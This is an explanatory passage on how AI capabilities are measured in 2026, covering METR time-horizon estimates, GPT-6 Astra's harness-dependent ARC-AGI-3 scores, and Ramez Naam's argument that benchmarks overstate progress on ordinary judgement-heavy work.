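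METR also measures models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR updated these measurements in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. METR had earlier put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. An increase from that to 40 hours in 13 months would mean a doubling every 3.7 months, although the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

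AI scores have risen even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve every puzzle, but the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The gap shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

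All these tests favour tasks with clear results. Ramez Naam, who had argued that designing minds gets disproportionately harder, examines AI's performance in ordinary work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks there than METR's chart would suggest. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart implied. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short period from which to judge a trend.

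METR's own update, which included tasks that require judgement, supports part of his criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these tasks than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

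More chips alone may not close this gap. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can score millions of attempts. But an expert may have to study a new test of AI or try it out before it is clear whether the test is useful, so a training run would get far fewer scores to learn from, however fast its computers were.
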